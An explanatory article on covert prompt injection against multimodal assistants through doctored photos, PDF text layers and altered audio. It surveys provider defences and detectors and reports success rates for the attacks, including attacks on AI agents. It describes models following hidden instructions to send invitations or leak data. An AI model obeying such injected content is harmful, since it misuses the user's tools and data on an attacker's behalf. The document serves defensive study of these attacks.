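People can't hear ultrasound or see text that forms only after the upload, however careful they are. They could refuse every file from a stranger, but they would lose much of the feature's usefulness, and that rule wouldn't have blocked Nadia's photo, which came from an acquaintance's account.

A careful user is more likely to notice an attack after the assistant has acted. About half of the successful attacks in Lee and colleagues' baseline tests showed up in the reply, and a user can spot an unexpected approval request or an unfamiliar address on an invitation without special equipment.

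A general intention to be careful seems to help little. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who said beforehand that they often checked AI output noticed 8.26 percent of attacks, and the others noticed 8.22 percent. Participants with low trust in the assistant during the task noticed 23.19 percent, compared with 7.02 percent for those with higher trust. Scepticism may have helped them notice attacks, or noticing a problem may have lowered their trust.

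The interrupting alerts worked much better for some tasks than for others:

| Task | Noticed with an opening notice | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

If 60 people saw the alerts, only about 20 did each task, so these figures are rough. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort of checking. A person can reread a cover letter in a minute, but checking a travel plan means looking up the prices again. The alerts also appeared only when the assistant's output was suspicious, so a real product would need software that had already detected a problem.

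## What can the provider detect or block that the user cannot?

A provider has access to the model's input and internal calculations, the activity of every other account, and the settings that control which tools the assistant can use. With this access, it can break any of the four conditions for a covert instruction channel. It can undo concealment by showing people what the model receives, prevent decoding by filtering the file, train the model not to obey, or stop delivery by detecting and blocking the carrier. It can also restrict the assistant's tools to limit the harm when all four conditions hold.

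### Showing the user the model input

A product can expose text that appears only when an image is resized by showing the user the resized copy before sending it. The preview must come from the same software that prepares the model's input and be large enough to read. Suppose a product shrinks Nadia's photo to 1,000 pixels wide but shows her a thumbnail 150 pixels wide. The extra reduction could blur the text away, and she would approve sending the model words she couldn't see.

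Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a product accepts nothing wider than 1,000 pixels and passes the file on unchanged, the user and the model get the same picture. Anyone with a 4,000-pixel phone photo would have to shrink it before uploading, which could also reveal the hidden text, but on the user's own screen. The firm advises against relying on whichever resizing method seems hardest to exploit, because the attack is not limited to the three common methods.

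A preview of the model input lets a person read text revealed by resizing. It does not expose an adversarial perturbation, because a perturbed photo need not contain any letters and looks like an ordinary photo in the preview. Subtracting the original photo would reveal the change, but the provider usually doesn't have the original.

Near-white lettering can be invisible to the user in both the upload and the preview. The provider can raise the contrast or list any text that its software finds in the picture.

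Playing back the recording as the model receives it is the audio equivalent of a preview. This would expose an ultrasonic command but not AudioHijack's echo, and in a live conversation the assistant might already have acted by the time it is played.

### Comparing the page with its text layer

Software can look for the mismatch in a PDF without the user's help by rendering the page as an image, running OCR on it and comparing the result with the text stored in the file. In the lease with a white second line, both versions contain "Notice period: two months", but only the stored text contains the white line. In Howard's altered quiz, the sixth problem and the notes to AI systems would have appeared only in the stored text.

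OCR makes mistakes, so a provider can't flag every difference between a file's text and the words OCR reads on the page. If OCR misreads 1 percent of a 3,000-word lease, 30 words will differ even in a harmless file. Most of these errors will be scattered, whereas a hidden instruction leaves a run of consecutive words that don't appear on the page. Flagging only such runs would remove many false alarms, but not all, because some harmless files deliberately include text that isn't visible, such as picture descriptions for blind readers.

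A stricter product could discard the stored text and give the model only what OCR reads from the rendered page. This would keep white-on-white text from the model, but it would also remove picture descriptions and expose every document to OCR errors. For email, the equivalent is to remove comments, invisible text and zero-width characters before the model receives the message.

These checks do not help against a legible instruction in a file that nobody opens, because the two versions match. They also fail when OCR cannot read the text, as with the distorted lettering in InkJect.

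### Filtering out the payload

Filters that destroy an injected instruction can also damage the content the user wanted the assistant to read. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested added noise as a defence on two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. With noise, the 3B model stopped obeying commands inserted into recordings, but its accuracy on clean recordings fell from 60.6 to 34.5 percent. On video, noise raised the rate at which the 7B model at least partly followed injected instructions from 18.7 to 35.8 percent.

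Milder filters, such as JPEG compression, leave a picture usable, but they work best against an attacker who did not expect them.

### Training the model to answer as if the payload were absent

Hong and colleagues' own defence, ERASE, which they published in October 2026, changes the model instead of the file. Training works as follows:

1. The researchers take a picture, recording or video that contains an injected instruction and make a copy with that part blanked out, using a white patch, silence or black frames.
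2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives the blanked version. The model in training, the student, receives the version with the instruction.
3. The student writes an answer. At each token, the researchers compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token.
4. They adjust the student to make its probabilities more like the teacher's.

The difference at each token is

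loss = sum over all tokens of P(teacher) × ln( P(teacher) / P(student) )

This is the relative entropy that Cachin used for steganography, with natural logarithms. The teacher still receives the rest of the file, so the student learns both to answer the user's question and to disregard the instruction. The finished model needs neither the teacher nor the location of a possible instruction.

The table gives results for the smaller model on recordings. ARGUS is an earlier defence that adjusts a model's internal state while it answers, and SecOPD is a related training method developed for text.

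| Defence | Correct answers, clean recording | Correct answers, injected recording | Injected command followed, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Added noise | 34.5% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| ARGUS | 59.4% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| SecOPD | 59.4% | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| ERASE | 61.2% | 60.1% | 0.0% |

Without a defence, the share of correct answers fell by almost 35 percentage points, although the model followed the command in only 18.4 percent of cases. The command evidently made many answers wrong even when the model did not follow it. ARGUS stopped the model from following the command almost every time, but it recovered few of the lost correct answers.

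Hong and colleagues measured this remaining influence by comparing each model's next-token probabilities with the command present and with it blanked out, averaging the relative entropy in both directions. The undefended model scored 6.26, ARGUS 5.15 and ERASE 0.0095. For scale, a model choosing between two words would score about 0.0095 if the command lowered the probability of its preferred word from 90 to 85.5 percent.

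With ERASE, there were also no successful image or video attacks on either model, and accuracy on unrelated tests stayed within one percentage point of the original 3B model's. ARGUS did much worse on those tests. Its audio version rejected 96.0 percent of the model's answers to school maths problems, which contained no attack.

The attacks, however, were easy to separate from the rest of the file. They were plain blocks of text beside a picture, clips of text in a video, or a synthetic voice inserted into a recording, and a person could have noticed any of them. In the main test, the injected instruction was only to produce a random string. Hong and colleagues say they did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker designs the payload around a known defence.

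ERASE also needs a region to blank out during training, but a perturbation can cover the whole photo, and blanking all of it would leave the teacher nothing to describe. The benchmark's tasks were questions about the media, so the results don't show whether the trained model would still order the items on a shopping list its user photographed.

### Warning the model

A provider can easily add a warning about injected instructions to the prompt. Chen and colleagues wrote one with examples of ordinary and hijacked exchanges and tested it on Voxtral-Mini. It lowered AudioHijack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for every kind of misbehaviour except refusals and phishing links.

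Warnings can backfire. In Hong and colleagues' video tests, a defensive system prompt raised the smaller model's rate of following injected text from 29.0 to 38.2 percent. Mentioning injected instructions may draw the model's attention to them, but Hong and colleagues do not establish the cause.

### Detecting an altered recording

Chen and colleagues also tried to detect AudioHijack in several ways:

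| Detector | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | The model's reply and the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean recordings |
| Masking | The model's predictions before and after hiding part of the sound | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Distortion | The model's predictions before and after changes such as resampling or filtering | AUC below 0.6 |
| Attention | The attention the model gives to the recording and to the user's request | Precision 0.98, recall 0.93 |

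AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean file. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches.

Masking removes a piece of a recording and checks how much the model's predictions change. The change should be larger for adversarial sounds than for ordinary recordings, because adversarial sounds often stop working when altered. This held to a degree, but when the threshold was set to make false alarms and misses equally common, both error rates were 21 to 36 percent. Distortion did little better than guessing, probably because it does not remove changes that imitate an echo.

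The attention detector looks for the shift in attention that AudioHijack relies on. The researchers calculated

deviation = attention to the recording − attention to the user's request

for each part of the network that assigns attention. If a model normally splits its attention 0.55 to 0.45, the deviation is 0.10. A hijacked model that splits it 0.90 to 0.10 has a deviation of 0.80. A simple classifier trained on these differences separated most attacks from clean recordings. Users of a closed product could not run such a test, because they have no access to the model's internal state.

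Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and steered attention less strongly. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, which means it missed 31 percent of attacks, up from 7 percent. It still had some value, but weakening it lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 percentage points at most.

### Separating the voices

When a second voice overlaps the user's, the provider can try to separate them. Liu and colleagues built such a defence in their July 2026 study. It does not need a stored sample of the user's voice, which suits devices that several people use. It blocks a request only if three checks all raise suspicion:

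1. Software splits the recording into a main track and a secondary one, and checks that the secondary track is loud enough to matter.
2. It converts each voice into a vector and calculates the cosine similarity. A low value suggests two different speakers.
3. It transcribes the secondary track to see whether it contains a meaningful command rather than, say, laughter.

Averaged over the ten disguises, attack success fell from 49.4 to 13.9 percent. The improvement was uneven:

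| Disguise | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 70.55% | 2.32% |
| Noise texture | 48.95% | 6.18% |
| Rapid pulses | 75.50% | 25.09% |
| Foreign language | 72.36% | 29.00% |
| Ultrasound | 81.55% | 33.95% |

On one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, this helped more than two defences that only added wording to the prompt, because those give the model a warning but leave the voices mixed together.

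Liu and colleagues counted false alarms by mixing harmless requests with background sound from real places, with 200 samples for each place. The defence raised no false alarms at a public station, 1 in street traffic, 2 on a bus, 3 in a park, 28 (14 percent) in a cafeteria and 70 (35 percent) in a small meeting room with several people talking. People often want an assistant to listen in meetings, but the defence is designed to detect meaningful sentences in another voice, which include colleagues' remarks.

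Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask the user to confirm the request in such cases, though they acknowledge that this is a real drawback. They also expect the defence to be less reliable against an attacker who replays or clones the user's voice. The defence is also unlikely to help against AudioHijack, because an altered echo does not add a second speaker.

### When a detector recognises banners instead of attacks

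A detector can score almost perfectly in a test without recognising what makes a file malicious. Li, Fan and Zhuang demonstrated this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (June 2026) using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that operates web browsers. They added banners containing malicious instructions to screenshots and trained a probe to detect the banners from the model's internal state, achieving an AUC of 0.998.

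They then put other banners in the same place, in the same style, and gave them to the same probe.

| Banner | AUC against clean screenshots | AUC for telling the malicious banner from this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe distinguished malicious instructions from gibberish no better than chance. It had mostly learned to detect banners containing text. Real webpages are full of these, from cookie notices to special offers, so a product that blocked them all would be useless.

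Instructions planted in the text of a webpage produced a similar problem. The probe's AUC there was only 0.705, but a formula that used four simple facts about each step, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, scored 1.000. The clean examples had no extra text, so any extra text identified an attack. A provider that receives a single file has no clean version to compare it with.

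The 0.489 is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.327 to 0.647, because the test set came from only 20 browsing sessions. Given the 0.718 for harmless instructions, the probe may also have picked up some of the meaning, although the researchers used only five such instructions. They tested one model in depth and don't claim that every probe has this fault. They argue that a detector needs testing against harmless files that resemble attacks. For the attention detector, that would include recordings in which someone legitimately speaks to the assistant.

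### Four hundred false alarms for each attack

Even an honest detection score can mislead, because tests contain far more attacks than ordinary traffic does. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how common covert instructions are, so suppose that 1 file in 10,000 contains one. A provider that applied self-review, with its 4 percent false-alarm rate, would get

9,999 × 0.04 ≈ 400

false alarms for every attack in the traffic. Since self-review catches only 28 percent of attacks, that makes more than 1,400 false alarms for each attack it catches. In general,

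share of alarms that are attacks = r × p / ( r × p + f × (1 − p) )

where p is the share of files that contain an attack, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. For self-review this gives 0.07 percent. If 1 file in 100 were an attack, the same detector would be right in 6.6 percent of its alarms.

The attention detector's precision of 0.98 would fall in the same way when attacks are rare. If half of the test recordings were attacks, its false-alarm rate was about 1.9 percent. At that rate, with 1 attack in 10,000 files, the detector would raise about 190 false alarms per attack, and only 0.5 percent of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, it could raise only about one false alarm per 10,750 clean files.

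Showing that a detector is that accurate takes a large test. If it raises no false alarms on n clean files, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Liu and colleagues' 200 requests with station noise therefore can't rule out a rate as high as 1.5 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean files with no false alarms.

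The harm from a false alarm depends on how the product responds. Stopping one attack isn't worth refusing 400 people's holiday photos. A product could instead describe a suspicious photo as usual but withhold the calendar and email tools until the user confirms. Most of the 400 would notice no difference, because they only wanted to know where the photo was taken and didn't need those tools.

The provider can also search across many accounts, which no single user can do. If the same harbour photo reaches 1,000 people and one of them reports a strange invitation, the provider can look for other copies of the photo, or for invitations from many accounts to the same outside address. An attacker can make the copies harder to find by making each one slightly different, and searching across accounts raises privacy questions.

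### Limiting what a payload can do

Every defence so far can miss, so a provider also has to plan for the payload that gets through. For a harmful tool call, the risk is roughly

chance of harm = chance the model obeys × chance the product permits the action × chance the user approves

Suppose the model follows 50 of every 1,000 payloads. If the product requires confirmation and users wrongly approve half the requests, 25 succeed. If the assistant has no permission to send invitations, and no other tool that could do the same job, none succeed, however clever the payload is. Detection and training reduce the number that succeed, but not to zero.

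This is the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task requires. To tell Nadia whether she is free in June, an assistant needs to see which days are taken, but not whom she is meeting, and it does not need permission to change anything. With that narrower access, instructions hidden in the photo could at worst extract a list of busy days, and only if some tool could send the list out.

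The drawback is that somebody has to decide what access each task requires. If Nadia asks a moment later to book the trip, the product must request more access or refuse. Broad permissions are popular because they avoid these interruptions.

A product can also keep the photo away from the step that uses the calendar. One copy of the model looks at the photo and has no tools, and ordinary software checks its answer before passing it to a second copy that has them. Without that check, a free-text answer could carry the hidden instructions to the second copy. If the software accepts only names from a list of towns, it will pass "Whitby" but reject "Whitby, and add this address to all appointments".

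Separation becomes harder as the task depends more on the file's contents. To add talks from a photographed conference programme to the user's diary, the software has to pass on their titles, and a title can be almost any sentence, including an instruction. Separation also doesn't guarantee that the answer is true. A doctored photo could still make the first model name the wrong town, and the product would then check the user's diary for a trip there.

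Asking the user to confirm is the remaining safeguard for actions that the assistant is allowed to take. The confirmation request should show the tool call itself, because a model asked to summarize it may already be following the attacker's instructions. In the AudioHijack tests, Voxtral-Mini tended to ask before it sent email, which stopped some thefts, but a confirmation rule in the surrounding software applies whatever the model outputs.

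People stop reading confirmation requests when they get too many, so a product has to reserve them for actions that are hard to undo or that send data to a new recipient. Less harmful actions then go ahead without confirmation. None of these limits help when the harm is in the reply itself.

### What the laboratories publish

AI companies now report tests of prompt injection in their system cards, the capability and safety documents they publish with new models. The most detailed 2026 figures concern agents. VentureBeat reports results from a card that Anthropic released on 5 February. According to SuperAlign, an AI security blog, the model tested was Claude Opus 4.6, acting as an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface.

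| Attempts by the attacker | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | Not given in either report |
| 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Attackers succeeded much more often when they could make repeated attempts. But if each attempt had had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one of 12 attempts would have succeeded about 90 percent of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would have. The actual success rate was lower, which suggests that attackers failed in some test scenarios whatever they tried and succeeded easily in others. The added safeguards prevented only about a quarter of the successes at 200 attempts.

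Attacks on the same model had a success rate of 0 percent after 200 attempts when it worked as a coding agent with a restricted set of terminal tools. A robustness figure for a model therefore means little without the setting in which it was measured.

Results from June are better. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. These results come from different tests, so they do not show that the weakness with graphical interfaces is gone.

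According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed in OpenAI's tests when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, the route that matters for a covert channel.

These figures provide little information about attacks through images and none about attacks through sound. An agent that operates a graphical interface typically works from screenshots, so the February test probably involved images, but the rates do not distinguish text that anyone could read from faint lettering or perturbations. Coding agents work mainly with text. None of the rates is for a doctored holiday photo, a scanned lease or a voice message. The rates also go out of date quickly. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Anthropic's November models, which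 includes a section on prompt injection in agents, so even the June figures are for models that Anthropic has since replaced.
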